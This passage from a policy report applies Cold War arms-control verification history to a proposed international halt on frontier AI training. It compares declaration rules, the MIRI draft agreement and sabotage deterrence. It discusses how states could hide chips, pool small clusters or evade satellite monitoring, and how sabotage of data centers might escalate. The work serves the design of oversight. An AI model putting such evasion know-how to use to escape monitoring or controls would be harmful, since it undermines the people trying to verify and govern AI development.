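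The Soviet government was slow to comply even though the rule was clear. It let Americans tour the site in 1987. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That October it transferred the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Shevardnadze admitted the violation on 23 October 1989, more than six years after the satellite had detected the radar.

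Reagan's advisers also disagreed about whether to declare a "material breach", which in international law would have entitled the United States to suspend some or all of the treaty. According to the staff paper, no agency wanted to suspend any of it. Opponents of the declaration feared that making a grave accusation without acting on it would look weak. The United States settled for refusing to sign any new treaty on strategic weapons until the violation was resolved. The Soviet government wanted such a treaty, so the refusal gave it a reason to back down.

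The exception for space tracking caused the reverse dispute in 2000, when Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty with a radar at Vardø, in Norway. American and Norwegian officials said the radar tracked debris in orbit, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty*. Theodore Postol, an American expert on such radars, thought the Russians had the stronger case.

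The United States left the treaty in 2002. Russia now operates a newer early-warning radar at Yeniseysk, according to *Early warning*, a web page that tracks the Russian system. That fits the CIA's view that the Soviet military had always wanted early warning from there.

Location and orientation don't limit what a data center can do the way they limit a radar. A radar on the border is worse at defending the interior, but a data center in Ulanqab can train a model about as well as one in Beijing. The nearest equivalents for data centers are size and power supply. A rule based on them would also stop some lawful projects, just as the ABM Treaty stopped what was probably a warning radar.

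### A photograph of the Urals power grid

American intelligence had tried to use electricity as evidence long before Krasnoyarsk. In the 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much nuclear weapons material the Soviet Union was making. A plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, in the Urals, separated uranium-235, the form of uranium that bombs need, and a complex at Kyshtym made plutonium. The CIA did not know what a third closed site, near Nizhnyaya Tura, was for. The Soviet government treated electricity supply in the region as secret.

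Henry Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, a secret 1967 article that the CIA released in 1994, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves got around this. Reeves had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston for a power company. In August 1958 he showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the July issue of *Ogonyok*, a Soviet illustrated magazine. It showed controllers in a Sverdlovsk control room and, on the wall behind them, a diagram of the Urals grid with its power stations, transmission lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture.

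Reeves had never seen a Soviet control room and didn't know what the symbols meant. He worked out the diagram in roughly these steps:

1. He found one station that he could recognise. A long panel in the lower left had its transmission lines arranged like those of the Kama hydroelectric station, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal.
2. He followed the lines. Soviet publications said that two lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the South Urals power station. This identified several more panels and showed that south was on the right.
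3. He tested his reading of the symbols. If certain dots stood for generators, the South Urals station should have eight and the Mid-Urals station five, because a British delegation had found those numbers in 1957. Both panels matched.
4. He looked for large substations that no city needed. There were three, and their positions fitted the atomic sites.
5. He filled in what the magazine had cropped. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of a line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk instead, so the line went to the uranium plant.
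6. He calculated the power. Ten lines served Verkh Neyvinsk, and he estimated how much they carried from the layout of the network and the output of the power stations connected to it.

The photograph was only a small part of the evidence. Reeves recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 photographs taken on the ground. Pictures from unmanned balloons confirmed the routes of some power lines.

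In April 1959, eight months after he had found the picture, Reeves estimated that the uranium plant received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%, about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. He estimated 150 MW for Kyshtym, give or take 30%, and up to 100 MW for the mystery site. In July a U-2 spy plane photographed the uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, and analysts concluded that his figure for it was about 10% too high. Their conclusion was also an estimate, based on photographs, and clouds hid Kyshtym. Still, a 10% error is smaller than Epoch AI usually expects when it estimates power from cooling equipment that it can see directly.

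Lowenhaupt had wanted overhead pictures of such plants for years. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* he lists what he hoped to learn from the pictures, including electricity use, cooling water, plant size and layout, and new construction. Analysts look for nearly the same things at data centers today.

### Why electricity said more about uranium

Reeves's figure was valuable because, as Lowenhaupt notes, a plant's output of bomb material is directly proportional to the power it consumes. The plant at Verkh Neyvinsk used gaseous diffusion, which means pumping uranium gas through a very long series of porous barriers, and the pumps need enormous amounts of electricity. In simple terms,

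uranium separated = electricity used ÷ electricity needed per unit

If analysts overestimated the plant's power use by 10%, they also overestimated its output by 10%, provided they had the right figure for its efficiency. They had a good idea of that figure from experience at Oak Ridge.

They also had to be fairly sure that nothing else was using the power, and the Urals had other heavy users, including an aluminium plant at Kamensk. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (July 1961) recorded a request to search aerial and satellite photographs of one part of the region for new industries that might explain its large power supply. The search "proved fruitless", though clouds hid some of the area.

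At Ulanqab the same search would turn up dozens of other data centers, most of them presumably lawful. An analyst who traced the power lines to one campus, as Reeves did, could still separate its supply from its neighbours'.

Efficiency is harder to estimate. Gas centrifuges, which later replaced diffusion, need only a few percent as much electricity for the same enrichment work, so an analyst who assumed diffusion would have badly underestimated a centrifuge plant's output. Analysts face a milder form of this problem when they don't know which chips a data center holds.

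The most important difference is that Verkh Neyvinsk used power on that scale only to separate uranium, while a data center can use the same power for permitted or forbidden work. A site full of H100s, with 1,000 MW for its computers, could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about three and a half days. A 10% error in the power figure would change that time by only about eight hours, but analysts couldn't tell from even an exact figure whether the chips were training.

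The CIA avoided this problem partly because it had an easier question to answer. It wanted to know how much uranium the plant could separate, and no agreement limited how the Soviet Union used that uranium. If an agreement had allowed fuel for power stations but not for bombs, as the later Iran nuclear deal did, a power draw of 1,000 MW would not have proved a violation either.

### Three inspections or seven

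Reeves only had to give a margin of error with his estimate, but the governments negotiating a nuclear test ban in the same years had to decide how much uncertainty they could accept.

The nuclear testing moratorium began with roughly matching pledges. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The moratorium became firm seven months later, after many hurried tests, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). It held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Better detection wouldn't have saved the moratorium, because the Soviet Union resumed openly.

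The main technical problem for a permanent treaty was detecting underground tests. Scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study detection methods, including air samples, sound waves and seismographs, according to the National Security Archive. The American government believed that it could detect explosions in the air and the ocean from outside the Soviet Union, but that the Soviets could conceal underground ones below five kilotons, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Seismographs record shaking in the ground, but in those years scientists could not always tell from the recordings whether the cause was an explosion or an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases, so the two sides bargained over how many visits to allow each year.

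The first three rows of this table come from Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, and the last from Jerome Wiesner's *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology* to John F. Kennedy, written around June 1963.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| November 1961 | not given | None |
| February 1963 | 7 | Perhaps 2 or 3 |
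| About June 1963 | At least 7, with 5 or 6 considered as a fallback | No more than 3 |

Experts could not simply calculate the right number of inspections, as an invented example shows. Suppose seismographs pick up 30 suspicious events a year, and inspectors choose at random which ones to investigate.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of five secret tests |
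|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 43% |
| 5 | 17% | 63% |
| 7 | 23% | 76% |
| 20 | 67% | Over 99% |

Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious events, which would raise these chances, but they might find nothing when they arrived, which would lower them. More inspections would reduce the doubt gradually, but no number would remove it. Even 20 might be too few if one secret test would be dangerous, while three might be enough if only a long series would matter and a modest chance of exposure would deter it.

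Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, tried to close the gap by taking account of where Soviet earthquakes occurred. About 38% were in the Kurile Islands and 35% in Kamchatka, both remote areas in the far east with few military secrets. He suggested accepting the Soviet figure of three inspections for the whole country and adding two more for the Kuriles alone. He thought this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere.

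His final recommendation allowed 15 inspections across the whole country and another 10 in the Kuriles over five years, with no more than four of the first group and three of the second in any one year. The United States could then make seven inspections in a single year, the number it had proposed, while the countrywide quota still averaged three a year.

Wiesner also wrote that the automatic seismic stations under discussion would add little to American detection. The two sides were deadlocked over these as well, with the Soviets again offering three and Washington wanting seven, and he thought the United States could accept three or drop them altogether. The president's own adviser therefore thought that at least part of the verification Washington demanded had hardly any technical value.

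In *Proving the Negative*, an essay that applies this history to AI, Daley (2026) argues that three and seven inspections were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The American record largely supports him. The demand fell from 20 to seven in less than three years, and Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Advances in seismology probably explain some of the fall, and critics at the time thought these advances had made even seven inspections unnecessary.

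The Soviet number is better understood as a limit on access. When the Soviet government withdrew its offer in 1961, it said the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". Wiesner wasn't sure the Soviet government wanted a treaty at all, and thought domestic politics might prevent Nikita Khrushchev from going above three.

Opponents of a ban could also use real technical doubts. Daley's example is cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cave. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters pointed to the difficulty and the risk of being caught.

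He expects the same arguments over a limit on AI training. Governments would have to agree on how large a secret training run they must be able to detect, how likely detection must be and how quickly it must happen. More intrusive monitoring would reduce uncertainty but expose more secrets, so the inspected side would be less willing to allow it. A government that wanted to block an agreement could always raise another possible way to cheat.

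### What the 1963 treaty left out

In July 1963, after years of deadlock, Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that didn't cover underground tests. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed the treaty 21 days later, on 5 August, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections on the ground. The treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side was willing to monitor from outside the other's territory.

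The treaty stopped most of the testing that spread radioactive fallout, but it did much less to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 nuclear tests underground.

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, which were hard to verify. A training halt could similarly restrict only new large data centers that satellites can see. Governments could probably agree on this sooner than on inspections. But the 1963 treaty banned all other nuclear tests, while this agreement would still allow training in every data center already built.

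## When building or power use should count as a breach: the proposed rules

The governments that signed the 1963 test ban left out the tests they couldn't verify. Negotiators of a training halt would have another option, which is to forbid something easier to see than training, such as a hidden data center or a large new one. Five rules run from the narrowest to the broadest:

1. Training only. A party breaks the halt by training a model beyond the limit, and nothing else counts.
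2. Declaration. Each party must report its large new data centers and explain what they are for. A missing report is a fault that the party can correct.
3. No undeclared sites. An unreported data center above a set size is as serious a breach as a forbidden run, whatever its chips are doing.
4. A capacity ceiling. Each party may hold only so much computing power.
5. A building ban. Any large new data center is a breach.

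Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals into categories, which show roughly who has proposed what. Four proposals limit training runs, but all four also control hardware, so none relies on the training-only rule. Seven include a registry of chip locations, which is close to the declaration rule but lists chips rather than buildings. Only one, a draft agreement by MIRI researchers, would gather large groups of chips into monitored facilities, and it comes closest to the rule against undeclared sites.

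Two of the proposals include caps on chip production, which would limit capacity indirectly. The categories don't include a limit on the computing power a country may hold or a ban on new sites, though someone may have proposed such a rule elsewhere. The closest thing to a building ban is the pause on data centers that some American governors have promised or imposed, but it isn't meant to enforce a training halt.

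### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text of MIRI's draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone, possibly for decades, from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and they call many of their numbers guesses.

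The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed when the agreement began. This would make it harder to get around the halt by improving a strong old model through reinforcement learning.

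Each party would have 120 days to find every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. The party would register the chips' location, type and number, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the agreement's technical body. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

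Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Parties couldn't spread their chips over more sites than inspectors could monitor. The draft suggests one possible standard: inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with international flights.

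Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume faster, less precise arithmetic than the earlier tables in this report. Under the tables' assumption, the larger run would take about five years. At either speed, a forbidden run on one unmonitored cluster would be impractical.

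A cheater could try to combine many small clusters. By the draft's calculations, a hundred of them would need about a week to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, ignoring losses from slow connections. The draft therefore treats chips as a single cluster if they work on the same job or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second between machines. It would also restrict research into decentralised training. These provisions would make such a combination illegal but not much easier to detect.

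Clusters of 16 chips are also far too small to find by satellite. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 H100s to be fairly easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For smaller sites they rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, and much of this evidence has to come from the state under suspicion.

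They also consider having parties declare the largest sites first, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents due in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. They cite the 1963 test ban as a precedent for working within the limits of verification, but warn that a slower schedule would give states more chances to hide chips.

### Verified power-off

A declared facility could still do forbidden training. If the technical body can't get enough assurance about what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off, even if nobody has proved a violation. Inspectors must then keep checking that the chips stay off.

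Electricity is much better evidence under this provision. High power use could come from running a chatbot or from training a model, but a hall that draws almost no power isn't training a large model. Inspectors would only have to check that the hall had no second power supply and that nobody had removed the chips.

For chips that remain in use, the draft lists power, heat and network measurements alongside inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, controls built into the chips, and rerunning declared jobs to check the results. Scher and colleagues think outside measurements would provide some clues, but that reasonable assurance would probably need a combination of the other methods.

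Owners could also connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links than inference, so the chips could still run a chatbot but would be poor at training. Slow cables would probably hinder the training of a new base model more than they would hinder reinforcement learning, which depends less on fast links.

The faster inspectors could cover the sites, the less the rules would disrupt lawful inference. Scher and colleagues expect that parties would at first need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown. They adopt an estimate of two to five years for developing monitoring hardware that could resist a capable state. If inspectors were scarce in the meantime, many chips serving ordinary queries might have to be shut off.

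The draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centers. Governments might refuse to sign without this exception, but it would give a cheating state an obvious place to train.

### Limits in three proposals

*A Narrow Path*, a proposal by Miotti and colleagues, sets much higher limits than the MIRI draft. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets limits between the two. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

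| | MIRI draft | Building the Pause Button | A Narrow Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans training runs above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Requires monitoring or a licence for runs above | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Limits further training of a finished model | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | no figure | Licence for changes that increase its capabilities |
| Bans clusters faster than | no figure | no figure | 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, about 10,000 H100s |
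| Requires monitoring or a licence for clusters above | 16 H100s | no figure | 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 100 H100s |

The 10²⁵ FLOP figure for "Building the Pause Button" is less firm than it appears in the table. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it there as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban. Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so he presumably considers this a fair reading, but in a treaty a ban would have very different consequences from closer scrutiny.

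Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. These reductions could be large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ after two years to have the same effect, and the 16-chip limit to about two chips. This decline is one of Scher and colleagues' main reasons for restricting research as well.

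The limit also determines which existing models developers could reproduce. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would ban another run of that size. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for the cluster but not for the run.

A developer would reach the cluster limit in *A Narrow Path* long before its limit on training runs, which the largest permitted cluster would need years to reach. If the ban on clusters above the limit applied regardless of use, it would also cover Colossus, unless xAI divided its 200,000 chips into separate clusters. Satellites can't show how an owner has connected the chips, so an inspector would have to check the cables.

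### How much a new site should raise suspicion

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A state initially believes there is a 5% chance that its rival is breaking the halt. It might then see either a large new campus that the rival has declared or a site that it has concealed.

| | New declared campus | Concealed site |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing it if the rival is cheating | 0.9 | 0.3 |
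| Chance of seeing it if the rival is honest | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 30 |
| Suspicion afterwards | 5.6% | 61% |

The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second. To apply it, the state converts its suspicion into odds, meaning the chance of cheating divided by the chance of honesty:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A suspicion of 5% gives odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 30 gives 1.58, or a probability of 61%. In 1,000 such cases, 50 rivals would be cheating, and 15 of them would be caught with a concealed site. Nine or ten of the 950 honest rivals would also appear to have one. So about 15 of every 25 discoveries would involve a cheater.

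A declared campus is much weaker evidence of cheating than a concealed site, even though a cheating rival is three times as likely to show one, because most honest rivals would build a declared campus too. The result for the concealed site depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The next table keeps the 0.3 fixed and varies the other two inputs.

| Suspicion at the start | Honest rival: 0.1% chance | Honest rival: 1% chance | Honest rival: 5% chance |
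|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 23% | 6% |
| 5% | 94% | 61% | 24% |
| 20% | 99% | 88% | 60% |

The chance of seeing this evidence from an honest rival has to account for the observer's mistakes. A satellite analyst may misidentify a chemical plant, or blame a government for smuggled chips that a company hid from it. If such errors are common, the right-hand column applies, and an observer who initially put the chance of a breach at 5% would still be fairly confident that the rival is honest, even after a discovery that looked like proof. Two analysts who agree on what a photograph shows could therefore disagree about whether to accuse the rival, because they started with different levels of suspicion.

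The rules also shouldn't count every new campus as separate evidence. Ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise a 5% suspicion to about 15%. But ten campuses in a building boom probably have the same cause, such as growing demand for chatbots, so together they may be little better evidence than one.

Finding no concealed site is only modestly reassuring. In the example, a cheater escapes notice 70% of the time and an honest rival shows nothing suspicious 99% of the time, so a search that finds nothing lowers the estimated probability of cheating only from 5% to 3.6%.

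Requiring countries to declare their data centers can make an undeclared site much stronger evidence of a breach, even without better satellites. If nobody has to declare data centers, honest countries will have plenty of undeclared ones, and finding another proves almost nothing. Once declaration is compulsory and easy, an honest government has little reason to leave a large site off the list.

### Testing the five rules

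The table compares how the rules would work for a rival that can see buildings and estimate their power but has no inspectors inside.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed breaches | Cost to lawful inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | Few, if the accuser must prove a run | Nearly all | None from the rule itself |
| Declaration | Late or incomplete reports | Runs at declared sites | Low |
| No undeclared sites | Forgotten, private or misidentified sites | Runs at declared sites or at sites too small to find | Low for large sites, higher for small ones |
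| Capacity ceiling | Errors in estimating capacity | Runs within the ceiling | High if the ceiling is low |
| Building ban | Every new site meant for lawful work | Runs at existing sites | High if demand is growing |

The training-only rule forbids what the parties want to prevent and leaves owners free to build as much as they like for inference. But no evidence available from outside can establish a breach, because the accused could always say that the new building or power use was for serving more users. The rule would work much better with trustworthy monitoring of the chips.

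The declaration rule would cost little, although owners might have to reveal tenants or expansion plans they want to keep from competitors. Its weakness is that a rival couldn't easily test the required explanations. Envision, for example, could say that its Ulanqab campus was for inference. The parties would learn more from facts they can check, such as location, size, power supply and opening date. A late report should be only weak evidence of a breach, since even the US government has struggled to count the cryptocurrency mines on its own territory.

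Under a rule against undeclared sites, an observer only has to establish whether a site is a data center and whether it is on the list. The observer doesn't have to prove what the owner intended, much as the radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty because of where it stood. The list should cover every data center above the chosen size, including those without AI chips, because observers can't reliably tell the two kinds apart by satellite. Listing an ordinary data center would be a very small burden on its owner.

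The size threshold is harder to choose. At 10 MW, satellites could help find violations, but a hidden site just below the threshold could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a few days. At 16 chips, the rule would match the strict training limit in the MIRI draft, but a rival would have little chance of finding violations from outside, and honest governments would probably overlook some university or company clusters. The parties could require declarations from 16 chips up but treat only a large undeclared site as equivalent to a forbidden run, so that the consequences are most severe where the evidence is strongest.

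Some hidden sites would belong to private owners who were also deceiving their own government. The MIRI draft makes each party responsible for everyone within its jurisdiction and requires a party that discovers a forbidden run to stop and report it. A rival could judge a government partly by whether it did so.

A capacity ceiling would address breakout time more directly, but it would have to be very low. A ceiling of 40,000 H100-equivalents would leave a year's margin before a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is only about 0.2% of the frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, if each chip matches one H100. A ceiling that low would end most lawful inference in the United States, while one near today's capacity would leave a cheater with more than enough chips for a forbidden run.

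The parties would also have trouble measuring capacity, because outside estimates of power and chip type are likely to contain errors. If a party complained only when its estimate was 40% above the limit, the other could exceed the limit considerably without consequences, but a party that complained at the first sign of excess would often be wrong.

A limit on production would be easier to check, because few factories make advanced chips. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China jointly cap annual output, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. In the long run,

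chips in service ≈ chips made per year × years each chip stays in service

If chips lasted four years, a cap of 2 million chips a year would eventually hold the stock near 8 million. Owners could raise that number by keeping old chips longer, and the cap would not affect the existing stock at first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place allows a quick breakout. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that preserving safe uses of AI was worth the extra risk if monitoring was strong.

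The building ban is the easiest of the rules to check by satellite, and the other side would have time to object before any chips arrived. If honest governments obeyed the ban, a large new site would also become strong evidence of bad faith, much as a hidden site does when governments must declare their sites. The parties could exempt projects that had poured foundations before an agreed date, since satellite images can settle most disputes about when that happened.

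A ban on building data centers would punish the country that needed more inference and leave the country with the most data centers free to train. It also wouldn't freeze computing capacity. If chips kept improving by a factor of 1.6 a year for the same power, an owner who replaced every chip in an existing hall after five years would have about ten times the computing power in the same building. The ban would therefore need a limit on chips as well, and that limit might make the ban unnecessary.

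Of the five rules, the one against undeclared sites makes the best use of what outsiders can see, but it leaves declared sites unchecked, so the MIRI draft also calls for inspectors.

### Sabotage instead of inspection

A state that can't inspect a suspicious site may still act on what it sees. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect such a state to attack. They argue that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other country, and that a country that lost control of one could destroy them all. Rivals would see both outcomes as threats to their survival, so they would disable the project before either could happen.

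Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which held that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, the expectation of sabotage would discourage a country from trying to build superintelligence alone.

A state could escalate its attacks in steps, starting with espionage, then secretly corrupting a rival's training run or making the rival's chips fail more often. It would next launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physically strike data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that building underground would protect a data center from these attacks, because construction would take three to five times as long and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

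They reject a moratorium on AI development as an alternative. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and keep developing AI. This objection is strongest against a halt that relies on promises or on satellites alone. The inspectors and power-off rules in the MIRI draft are meant to answer it, but no government has tested those on this scale.

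Under MAIM, states would still have to interpret construction. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a giant American project to build superintelligence in the desert would be easy to see by satellite and would alarm China. They want states to distinguish such projects from data centers that only serve consumers. They think a credible threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it was complying.

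### The dispute over red lines

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would often misread signs of a rival's AI progress. In its main example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. A treaty with a building ban or a low capacity ceiling would count such civilian projects as breaches and attach a military response to them.

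An observer who counted only chips and data centers could also miss an advance in algorithms. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that, according to AI Frontiers, took much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Work spread across many laboratories would be harder to track, a sudden breakthrough could leave little time to check, and spying to find out more could provoke a crisis. If each side also feared that the other was about to strike, it would have a reason to strike first.

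MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) focuses on the red line, the act that would trigger an attack. Deterrence works only if the other side can't get what it wants without crossing the line, and both sides know where the line is and can tell when somebody has crossed it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "destabilizing" projects without defining them precisely. MIRI also finds their argument about inspections circular, since a state would have to threaten sabotage to gain access but would need access to know whether the threat was justified.

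In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts mutual sabotage with nuclear deterrence, which rests on a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a country could add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Cleanview's figures show how this might look in practice. When a country starts dozens of data centers every quarter, it's hard to say which one should count as a breach.

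Delaney also collects arguments on the other side. Ambiguity can deter. NATO, for example, doesn't specify exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down. Small attacks could also reveal a state's limits before anyone fired a missile. He puts the chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%. He multiplied three of his own estimates to get this figure: 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, 60% that it would then act, and 60% that the United States would back down. A modest change in any of them would change the result considerably.

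In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks suggests a more definite red line, for example thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He thinks this would probably take months to produce a superintelligence and would be noticeable enough to disrupt. MIRI replies that the process might be too fast to disrupt, and that a line so close to the danger leaves little room for error.

Construction and electricity use wouldn't reveal that this red line had been crossed either. Thousands of AI systems doing research would be running inference, and from outside they might look like any busy AI service. A training halt that left inference unrestricted might permit much of their work, up to the point where they trained a better model. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as further training.

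In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states would probably want to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone endorsed the idea, and that stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it also makes accurate evidence more important, because a state already inclined to attack can do great harm if it misreads a construction site.

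MIRI would move the red line earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A rival could monitor either more easily than it could monitor automated research. A red line based on large data centers would have the same drawback as a capacity ceiling or a building ban, because it would also cover those that serve ordinary users. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

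### How sure a state should be before it acts

The evidence a state needs depends on what it plans to do. Acting makes sense if

chance of cheating > harm of acting against an honest rival ÷ (that harm + harm that acting would prevent if the rival is cheating)

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that stopping a real breach would prevent 20 units of harm and that demanding an inspection of an innocent site does 1 unit. The threshold for demanding an inspection is then about 4.8%. The 5% suspicion from the earlier example exceeds that, so the state should want routine inspections even without a suspicious building.

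If attacking an innocent site does 20 units of harm and sabotage prevents all the harm from a breach, the threshold for sabotage is 50%. The 61% suspicion after a concealed site is discovered would then seem to justify it. MIRI, however, expects sabotage mostly to delay a project. If it prevented only half the harm, the threshold would rise to 67% and the attack would no longer be justified. The threshold would be higher still if a mistaken attack might start a war.

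Requesting an inspection could also change the estimate before anyone had to decide. Suppose a cheating state would refuse 90% of the time and an honest state 20% of the time, perhaps to protect military secrets. A refusal would raise the estimated probability of cheating from 61% to 88%. If the rival let the inspectors in and they found only lawful work, the probability would fall, and it would fall further the better they could check the chips.
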